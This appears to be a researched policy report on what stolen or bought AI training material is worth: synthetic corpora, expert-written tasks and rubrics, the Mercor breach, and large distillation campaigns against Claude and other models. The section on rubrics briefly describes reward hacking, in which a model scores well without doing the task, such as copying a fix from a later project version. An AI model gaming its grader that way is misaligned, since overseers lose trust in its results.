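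They agree that the generator needn't be strong. Kang and colleagues saw no reliable benefit from generators larger than about 8 billion parameters. For Niklaus and colleagues, 1 billion was usually enough, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. Anyone can download generators of that size, so a rival doesn't need a frontier model to rewrite the web. (Training on a frontier model's answers can teach a rival's model other things, such as how to reason through hard problems.)

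Making synthetic text is also affordable. Niklaus and colleagues made FinePhrase, a free set of 486 billion synthetic tokens, in about 14,700 H100-hours, which would cost about $29,000 at $2 per hour. Private sets can be much bigger. The 20-trillion-token dataset in *UberWeb* (2026) includes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating 8 trillion tokens would cost about $500,000 at FinePhrase's speed, or about $15 million at the speed of an earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter generator.

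### Does synthetic text ruin models?

A common worry about synthetic text is model collapse. If each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, unusual facts and phrasings get rarer each time, and the text eventually becomes bland and repetitive. If this happened in practice, a stolen store of human writing would be much more valuable.

In practice, developers keep real text in the mix, which removes most of the problem. Niklaus and colleagues compared models trained only on rewritten pages with models trained on half rewritten pages and half web text:

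| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Only the maths problems beat DCLM's 13.8 without web text, but all four formats beat it when half the text came from the web. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, though mixtures containing textbook-style text did show the pattern the theory predicts.

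Both studies tested a single round of training on text from an existing model, so they can't rule out damage that builds up slowly over many generations. But a rival can get human writing for free. The 240-trillion-token pool behind DataComp-LM contains only pages crawled before 2023, when the web had far less chatbot text.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters usually split AI progress into more compute and better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better data. His main example is that Qwen 3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but is vastly more capable. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen's data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test models on. He also points out that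 the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each earn around $1 billion. If he is right, data might be the most valuable thing a rival could steal from a lab.

Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and he suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran almost exactly this experiment, combining seven model recipes with seven public corpora, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Training on the 2025 corpus, from *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), took 12 times less compute than training on the 2019 corpus to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2025 model recipe took 3.7 times less than the 2019 one.

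Those gains multiply to 44 times. But when Patel and Han changed both at once, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. The two gains seem to overlap, so 12 times probably overstates what the newer text adds for a developer that already has a modern recipe. The runs also used less than a millionth of GPT-4's compute. Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering, because they have room to learn from mediocre text too, and because a heavily filtered corpus runs out sooner and has to be repeated.

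Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tried to account for all the savings in training compute between 2012 and 2023. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers and adopting Chinchilla's ratio of text to model size made up 88% of the savings they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. They attributed at most a threefold saving to better data, but they took that figure from other papers and ran no experiments on datasets.

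The two results conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their study leaves out the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also judged models by test scores, which the designers of newer corpora were trying to raise, while Gundlach and colleagues used loss. Millidge's claim therefore holds up fairly well for small models' test scores since 2019, but poorly for the whole period since 2012.

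Epoch AI's Anson Ho isn't sure that either explanation is enough. Some estimates leave out models trained on synthetic data and still find very fast progress. But models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains that more easily than changes whose benefits grow with scale.

Even if Millidge is right about the past, a rival may not gain much by stealing data. Every corpus in Patel and Han's experiment was public, so a rival could have had the whole twelvefold gain by downloading the text.

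### The corpus, the recipe and the free alternative

A thief could take the finished corpus or the recipe for making it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates that Olmo 3's pre-training text takes up about 24 terabytes. The recipe's prompts, thresholds and mixing proportions would fit in a short document.

A rival that knows the recipe for a dataset built from public web text can often make its own version. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the Japanese project LLM-jp wanted to avoid the licence restrictions on FineWeb-Edu, which was built with the help of a Llama model, so it followed the published procedure using Qwen instead. Ettinger and colleagues did the same with two synthetic datasets. Their copy of a maths dataset raised MATH scores by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, while their copy of a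 Python dataset raised scores on a coding test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3. A recipe also stays useful longer than the data it produced, because a developer can apply it to newer web pages.

Whatever the thief takes, the rival gains only the improvement over the best free text. Nobody outside a frontier lab has trained the same model on the lab's private corpus and on an open one, so we must estimate that improvement from other comparisons.

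Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model was trained entirely on public data, while Qwen 2.5 32B's training data is secret. Olmo is 3 points behind Qwen in maths, 8 in science and 9 in code, but 11 points ahead in a broad set of question-answering and language tests. The models differ in more than their data, but a large advantage from secret data would probably show up more consistently.

Another comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. *BeyondWeb* (2025) claims 7.7 times faster training, but the private corpus beat the strongest open synthetic set in the comparison by only 2 to 3 points. Eight months later, FinePhrase, which is free, beat what appears to be the same open set by 3.6 points. The tests were different, so FinePhrase may not be better than BeyondWeb, but a private corpus's lead can shrink fast.

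Patel and Han's figures let us turn a lead in time into a saving in compute. Public corpora improved by about 1.5 times a year, so a private corpus that is one year ahead would save a rival about 1.5 times its compute. The table also includes a factor of 3, which according to Gundlach and colleagues covers the differences between most of the older web corpora tested in DataComp-LM:

| Private corpus compared with the best free one | Compute saved | Months, g = 12 | Months, g = 50 |
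|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 1.5× | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Two years ahead | 2.3× | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| As far ahead as the best older web corpora were of most others | 3× | 5.3 | 3.4 |

The lower rows could easily overstate the savings for a frontier-sized model if large models do gain less from filtering. Some evidence points the other way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes about half of the efficiency gains in small models to advantages specific to one company. But those advantages include methods as well as data, and the same analysis attributes the improvement at the frontier to scale.

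The estimate would be too low for a corpus with a lot of good text that isn't on the open web, because no filter or generator can recover facts a rival has never seen. But collecting unusual text doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues gathered 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites, and converted them to text. They kept fewer than half and put the results online for anyone to download.

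## What are expert-made examples, grading rubrics and practice environments worth?

Professionals write much of the material that labs use after pre-training, and little of it is free to download, so a theft could give a rival something it lacks. But the rival would still have to pay for the computing needed to train a model on it, which often costs more than the material. It may also be able to buy similar work from the same suppliers. Stealing material that would cost $1 billion to replace would save a lab with a frontier-sized budget about a week, and a much poorer rival one or two months.

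### A task, its rubric and its checker

Suppose a lab wants its model to do a junior banker's work. An experienced banker writes a task: read a folder containing a company's accounts and a draft loan agreement, then write a memo on whether the company could break the agreement's debt limit next year. The environment is a copy of the banker's working setup, with the folder, a spreadsheet program and a search tool. The rubric lists what a good memo contains:

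- It gives next year's ratio of debt to earnings as 3.8, within 0.1.
- It notices that the agreement leaves leases out of the definition of debt.
- It warns that one customer provides 40% of sales.
- It uses no figures that aren't in the folder.

A short program can check the ratio. The other items take some judgment, so a second language model reads the memo alongside the rubric and marks each item as met or not. The marks add up to the score used in reinforcement learning.

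Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe real practice environments, including working copies of Excel, Airbnb and a Bloomberg terminal. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often holds only one, such as fixing a saved version of a software project in which some tests fail.

Code was an early focus of AI training because a computer can check whether a program works. No such test exists for advertising copy or a financial analysis, so AI companies pay people to write criteria for judging them. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on these workers, follows a copywriter hired by Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals to make training data. Hundreds of contractors on the copywriter's project invented requests that a user might send a chatbot. For each request, they spent several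 hours writing an ideal answer and a long list of criteria. Reviewers then checked the work.

The web has plenty of finished memos, but rarely the source files the writer worked from, and almost never a rubric for grading the result. A usable rubric also has to resist reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. In a coding environment, for example, the model might look up a later version of the project and copy the fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it fairly easy to hire experts, but much harder to manage them and check their work.

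### How few examples can be enough

A rival might need very little of this material. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written, each with a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with 30 questions, the model's score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the software made it keep working past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 questions gave 53%, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave 37%. Selection seems to matter more than quantity here, although the gap between 50% and 37% is only four questions.

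In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues trained a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57% on the same test. When they trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same kind of data, it scored only about 10%.

That comparison supports the main objection to these experiments, which is that the examples draw out skills the model already learned in pre-training. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's score on 500 maths problems by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Llama and Olmo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. So Qwen apparently already had a lot of maths ability that almost any further training would bring out.

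Other work suggests that larger amounts of material can do more than that. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, and the resulting model solved some problems that the base model never solved despite many attempts. In *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), results kept improving as the number of reasoning examples grew to 1.2 million.

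The *s1* and *LIMO* examples are free, so stealing a similar set of maths problems would be nearly worthless. Professional work is a better test of what expert material adds. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Mercor had specialists write 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or about 54 more tasks solved at the first attempt. But Mercor was testing its own product, and it may have written the test tasks in a similar style to the training tasks. The published result also doesn't include a comparison with free environments, which a rival would otherwise use.

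### What labs pay

Barber and Denain collected typical prices, including a figure for website copies from the research firm SemiAnalysis:

| What the lab buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the shared price |

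Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that, or $560 million, came from foundation model developers. Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

But labs spend far more on compute. In September 2025, Anthropic was reportedly discussing spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare that with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The ratio is about 5%, but this is only a rough guide because the two companies differ in size.

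Compute also makes up most of the cost of a single task. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning. If a rival obtained 10,000 stolen tasks, it would avoid the $2 million to $20 million it would have cost to buy them, but would still spend about $24 million on training. The theft would therefore cut the total cost by about 8% to 45%.

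A theft can also be valued by asking what else the rival could do with the money it saves. Assume it would have bought $1 billion of environments and now spends that sum on compute instead. The conversion formula then gives the following:

| Rival's yearly compute budget | Increase in compute | Months gained, g = 12 | Months gained, g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 billion | 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $5 billion | 20% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
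| $2 billion | 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 |

No single theft is likely to be that large, since $1 billion is more than Mercor charged all its customers in half a year. But these figures cover only the money, not the time a rival would need to commission the work. They also apply only if someone would sell the rival material of the same quality.

Prices are a loose guide to value for other reasons too. A lab buys a task only if it expects to gain at least what it pays. The actual gain could be much larger, because competition between suppliers pushes prices down towards the cost of making the task, or smaller, because buyers misjudge quality. Company valuations are an even worse guide. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷* describes how the supplier AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April 2026 to a reported $3.2 billion in September, but the material it had already sold can hardly have become ten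 times as useful.

The premium for exclusive use may reflect the number of potential buyers more than the harm a rival could do with the material. A supplier that sells to one lab gives up its sales to the others. If it would otherwise have found four or five buyers, it has to charge four or five times as much to earn the same amount. The lawyer and policy researcher Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, instead treats the premium as direct evidence of what it is worth to keep material from rivals.

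### The Mercor breach

Suppliers hold material from several labs, which makes them attractive targets. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use to connect their software to language models. Mercor was one of the companies affected. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the data industry, reports that 4 terabytes of data leaked and that Mercor then faced class-action lawsuits.

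The amount of data is a poor measure of its usefulness for training. According to the inventory that circulated afterwards, about three of the four terabytes were files such as interview videos, screenshots of contractors' desktops and identity documents, and most of the rest was Mercor's source code. The part that mattered to AI labs was a much smaller set of project records, which reportedly included tasks, rubrics, model answers and experts' judgments of those answers. Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, said that training data from every major lab was now available to China.

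That goes well beyond what is established. No one has confirmed how complete the labs' material was, whether a rival obtained it, or whether anyone has trained a model on it. Much of the material may also have fallen short of a working environment. To train a model in a simulated office, a rival needs the software, the files and a working checker as well as the text of a rubric.

Meta paused its work with Mercor, and 茄子, citing Wired, wrote that the pause was still in place in late July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers that month. By June Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year, and in November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The labs had reason to stay even if they thought a lot had leaked,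 because leaving Mercor wouldn't have recovered the files and they still needed new tasks.

### What a rival could do with the files

The easiest use would be to train directly on the experts' ideal answers. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer this kind of training because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. A rival could also use stolen tasks as templates. The Olmo team made 100 variants of each practice problem in a maths set, and a rival could do much the same with a banker's memo by changing the company, the accounts and the loan terms. Each variant would need a new correct answer, which for professional work may take another expert to produce.

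The records would also show what a lab is trying to improve. Some labs build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential, so they evidently think competitors could use the information. A rival might learn that a leading lab had ordered thousands of tasks in one type of office software and very few in another, which would help the rival decide what to buy. It wouldn't learn whether those choices had improved the lab's models unless the files also contained results from the trained models.

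A rival could also train on any test questions among the files, but that would raise its scores more than its ability.

Stolen tasks also come with faults. Huxiu reports that OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and has stopped using the benchmark. A thief can't send a broken task back to the supplier as a customer can, and so has to find and repair the fault or waste compute on a task that rewards the wrong thing.

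How fast the haul goes stale depends on the rival's own model. Reinforcement learning compares different attempts at the same task, so a task teaches nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If a model succeeds a fraction *p* of the time, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it solves the task only once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to 6%, and the rival usually pays for 64 attempts and learns nothing. Tasks can also become too easy, and Barber and Denain were told that a lab might drop a task once its model passes about 70% of the time.

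The tasks a frontier lab is using now may therefore be too hard for a rival several months behind, while those it recently dropped could be about right. Old tasks can thus be worth more to the thief than to their owner. Once the rival's model catches up with them, however, the rival needs new ones. Labs constantly order more tasks after seeing where their models still fail, and a single theft doesn't include those later tasks.

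### Selling the same work to Chinese labs

A rival can often buy similar material instead of stealing it. Dagher notes that virtually no American law covers sales of training data to Chinese AI companies, and wants the government to extend its restrictions on sales of personal data to cover those sales. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes, that estimate came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers labelling in general, with no separate figure for environments.

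The evidence on particular sales is patchy. SemiAnalysis believes Surge AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these helped greatly to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. ChinaTalk named nine American companies in all, but the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied.

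Founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two other data companies, publicly criticised Mercor in December 2026 for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue. He denied that Mercor was helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Both companies compete with Mercor for contracts, so their founders have a commercial reason to criticise it. Mercor has a commercial interest too, since it plans to open an Asian office next year and win more clients there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

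At Mercor's June rate, 1% of its revenue would be $20 million a year. That is at most 4% of the $500 million estimate, so if both figures are right, other suppliers account for nearly all the trade. Still, at $1,000 per task, even $5 million would buy 5,000 tasks, more than twice as many as Mercor used in its Qwen experiment.

It is harder to define what counts as a customer's secret, because suppliers can adapt an environment for another buyer or sell the same standard dataset several times. A supplier that has spent a year learning from one lab which rubrics work will probably write better rubrics for the next lab, even if it shares none of the first lab's files. This transfer could be worth more than a stolen batch of tasks and would be much harder to detect.

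### Could China make its own?

The value of a theft also depends on what Chinese labs can produce at home. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS, calls China's industry for expert data and environments relatively underdeveloped. It suggests that Chinese developers may harvest answers from American models partly for this reason. Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and also found almost no data industry comparable to the American one.

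The labs may have enough data despite the weak market. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes on Chinese labs, describes researchers who spend a lot of time building environments by hand because they find purchased data poor. ByteDance and Alibaba have in-house annotation teams to support this work.

Beren Millidge thinks Chinese labs are short of expert-made material mostly by choice. China has plenty of experts who could write material as good as the American suppliers', and Millidge expects that an industry to supply it could grow quickly if labs needed one. On this view, the labs use other models' answers because hiring and managing people is slow and expensive.

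Events since the spring support Millidge's view on speed. ByteDance, which once relied mainly on its own data, has shifted towards buying it from outside, according to Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026). In September UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was reportedly raising about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance that pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) per task.

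Data quality is catching up more slowly. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese market, describes a 5-million-yuan order passed down through so many subcontractors that the final rate was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only the first 5% of the data was done carefully, and the rest was padding. Chinese labs now train models with and without each supplier's data to see whether it helps, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't.

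According to the same Huxiu investigation, the Chinese boom is about half a year behind Silicon Valley's. Stolen rubrics could shorten that delay by showing new suppliers what demanding buyers accept. But they would help less with maintaining quality when hundreds of people produce the work, the problem Barber and Denain heard about most often in the American industry.

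## How much output have rivals taken from American models?

A rival that can't easily buy expert work can collect a stronger model's answers instead. Anthropic has published by far the largest counts. It attributes about 190 million exchanges with its Claude models to five Chinese labs between March and July 2026. Those exchanges could total anywhere from 0.2 trillion to 5 trillion tokens, because Anthropic hasn't said how long they were. Even the low end is about ten times the size of a large public fine-tuning set, though much of the text may never have been used for training.

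### The disclosures of 2026

In February, Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

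On June 10 Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives the letter's figures: 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, from almost 25,000 accounts. Then, on September 10, came Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accuses seven labs and has counts for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
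|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

There is no count for the other two labs, MiniMax and SenseTime. The totals are a poor way to rank the labs because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

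The two Alibaba figures overlap in May and early June, so we can't add them. The letter's figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Subtracting the letter's total from the September figure leaves at least 122 million exchanges for the eight weeks after June 5, or 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after the letter, or Anthropic later found traffic that it had missed.

On September 30, OpenAI reported 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts, all meant to extract its models' hidden reasoning (Downing, 2026, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). This is far below Anthropic's counts, probably because it covers only one kind of request. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking parts of the campaign to Moonshot.

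### From exchanges to tokens

In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, the February exchange counts for Moonshot and MiniMax come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks is enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

That assumption may be much too high as an estimate of how much new text the labs got. Anthropic seems to count each request and its response as one exchange, since it uses "requests" and "exchanges" for the same Xiaomi figure. When a model works through a long coding task, the software usually resends the whole conversation at every step. If a task takes 40 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens, the 40 exchanges together carry 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 40,000 = 820,000 tokens, or about 20,000 per exchange, which is within Lambert's range. But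 only 40,000 of those tokens are new, or 1,000 per exchange.

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba's busiest day also make the high estimates look doubtful. Nearly 3 million exchanges from about 3,500 accounts is roughly 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens of new text, each account would have averaged 100 to 250 tokens a second over the whole day. An account could do that by running several tasks at once, but at 1,000 tokens per exchange it would need only 10 tokens a second. But Alibaba was collecting written-out reasoning as well as answers, which can add many thousands of tokens to an exchange.

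| Count | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February | 16.4 million | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| All five labs, September | 190 million | 190 billion | 1.9 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

For comparison, Lambert puts the supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 at 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, describes about 800,000 fine-tuning examples, which would be 6.4 billion tokens at 8,000 tokens each. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected almost twice that much text in its two weeks in July. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, the five labs would have collected nearly as much text as Olmo 3's pre-training corpus.

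However, many of the exchanges were not worked examples for a model to copy. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, and says that most of them cleaned up reasoning Zhipu had already collected. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, and a grade may be only a few tokens long. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training environments. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Lambert says that most distillation uses a lot of model output to produce a small amount of good training text.

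The US government's estimate sounds far smaller. On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation. It puts the total since late 2024 at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Anthropic's February and June figures alone add up to 45 million exchanges, or at least 45 billion tokens at 1,000 per exchange.

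The simplest explanation is that the agencies were writing loosely, since 400 billion tokens is also "billions". They may also have counted only the models' answers, or only the traffic they could confirm themselves. Their statement that Z.ai alone took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 fits the lower token estimates better. Anthropic's 3.4 million exchanges for Z.ai would be 3.4 billion tokens at 1,000 per exchange, but 34 to 85 billion by Lambert's assumption. This is weak evidence, because the agencies and Anthropic may not have been looking at the same traffic.

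### Problems with the evidence

Outsiders can't check the exchange counts, which all come from companies that say they are victims. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it already supported restricting chip exports to China and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for doing so. The company says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence using internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it hasn't published the underlying records.

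The counts almost certainly understate how much rivals have taken in total, because they cover only what Anthropic detected on its own models. Google has reported one campaign and OpenAI one type of request. The counts also leave out conversations that labs bought from resellers, which is how Anthropic says SenseTime got some of its material. But they could easily overstate how much output rivals used for training, because a company that sells access to a model can see what it sent but not what the buyer did with it.

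The evidence that a rival trained on the output it took is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product plans. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not say how many of the 151 million exchanges went into any of them.

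The agencies' advisory has a different problem, which is that some of its dates don't work. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of them didn't exist yet when DeepSeek released the original versions:

| Period | Listed American models released | DeepSeek models released |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini | V3, R1 |
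| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, GPT-4 Nano | Updates to V3 and R1 |
| July and August 2025 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | V3.1 |
| September to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2 |

(This assumes that "GPT-4 Mini" means GPT-4o mini and "GPT-4 Nano" means GPT-4.1 nano, as no models have exactly those names.)

The agencies probably mean the whole V3 family. They seem to do the same with MiniMax, listing Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, even though M2 came out a month earlier. Later V3 versions explain the model names but not the dates, since GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. The only version that could plausibly have used Sonnet 4.5's output is V3.2, whose final version came out in December.

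The advisory's best-known claim is that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and only the three oldest models on the list could have contributed to V3. The list doesn't show how much they did, and none of the three is a reasoning model. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning for R1, but o1, the obvious source, isn't on the list.

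The advisory is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report on Moonshot. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was made by Zhipu, which gave up. Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from a reseller, or the agencies could have intelligence that Anthropic lacks. It is unknown how much Fable output went into training Kimi K3.

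The agencies go further and infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development. But scale alone can't support that inference, because a lab might gain less from millions of requests than from a few thousand good ones.

### Is it theft?

Google calls the campaign against Gemini intellectual property theft. In April, a White House memo similarly accused Chinese labs in general of exposing "proprietary information", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). When US officials accused Moonshot of IP theft over Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). Anthropic has since published its count of 23 million exchanges for Moonshot, but the count runs to the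 end of July, so some of the exchanges came too late to help train Kimi K3.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation. Chen and Li (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson called the claims groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The accused companies have said much less. The three labs named in February had not responded when TechInformed published its story. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times in June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies in the September advisory replied to requests for comment.

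Anthropic's complaint is narrower than an accusation of theft. The company calls distillation a legitimate training method but objects to labs doing it covertly, on a huge scale and without permission, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on access from China. It also alleges that the networks supplying the labs used stolen payment cards and credentials. If so, that is a crime against the cardholders, regardless of what the labs did with the answers.

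The ministry has a point about common practice. Lambert notes that the terms of service have for years banned training competing models on a company's outputs. Academics and small developers worried about this in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded and nobody took action against them. Breaking the terms is therefore fairly normal in the field, but using thousands of false accounts to do it is not.

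The word "theft" fits hidden reasoning traces better than ordinary answers, because the developers never offered the traces for sale. A customer who pays for an answer is entitled to have it, and the dispute is over what the customer may then do with it.

Some of the output was hardly worth taking. The agencies' list of Moonshot's sources includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could run the model on its own chips and produce as much text as it liked.

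## How much does training on another model's answers raise capability?

For a lab with much less compute than the leading labs, training on a stronger model's output can probably raise capability as much as using several times more compute would, saving roughly three to eight months. But a rival could get much of that gain from free models, the best of which is about three months behind the closed ones. Copying a closed American model therefore adds less, perhaps one to three months. These estimates are rough because nobody has measured the gain directly in an experiment.

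### Four uses of a stronger model

CNAS describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model (the teacher) to train its own (the student). In the simplest, the developer sends the teacher thousands of tasks and fine-tunes the student on the answers. The developer can also collect reasoning traces, so that the student learns how to work through a problem as well as how to present the result.

The teacher can also clean data the developer already has, by finding duplicates, junk and subtle errors in reasoning. Finally, it can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Checking a sum doesn't require a strong grader, but checking whether a large program kept all its features when it was rewritten in another language requires a very capable one.

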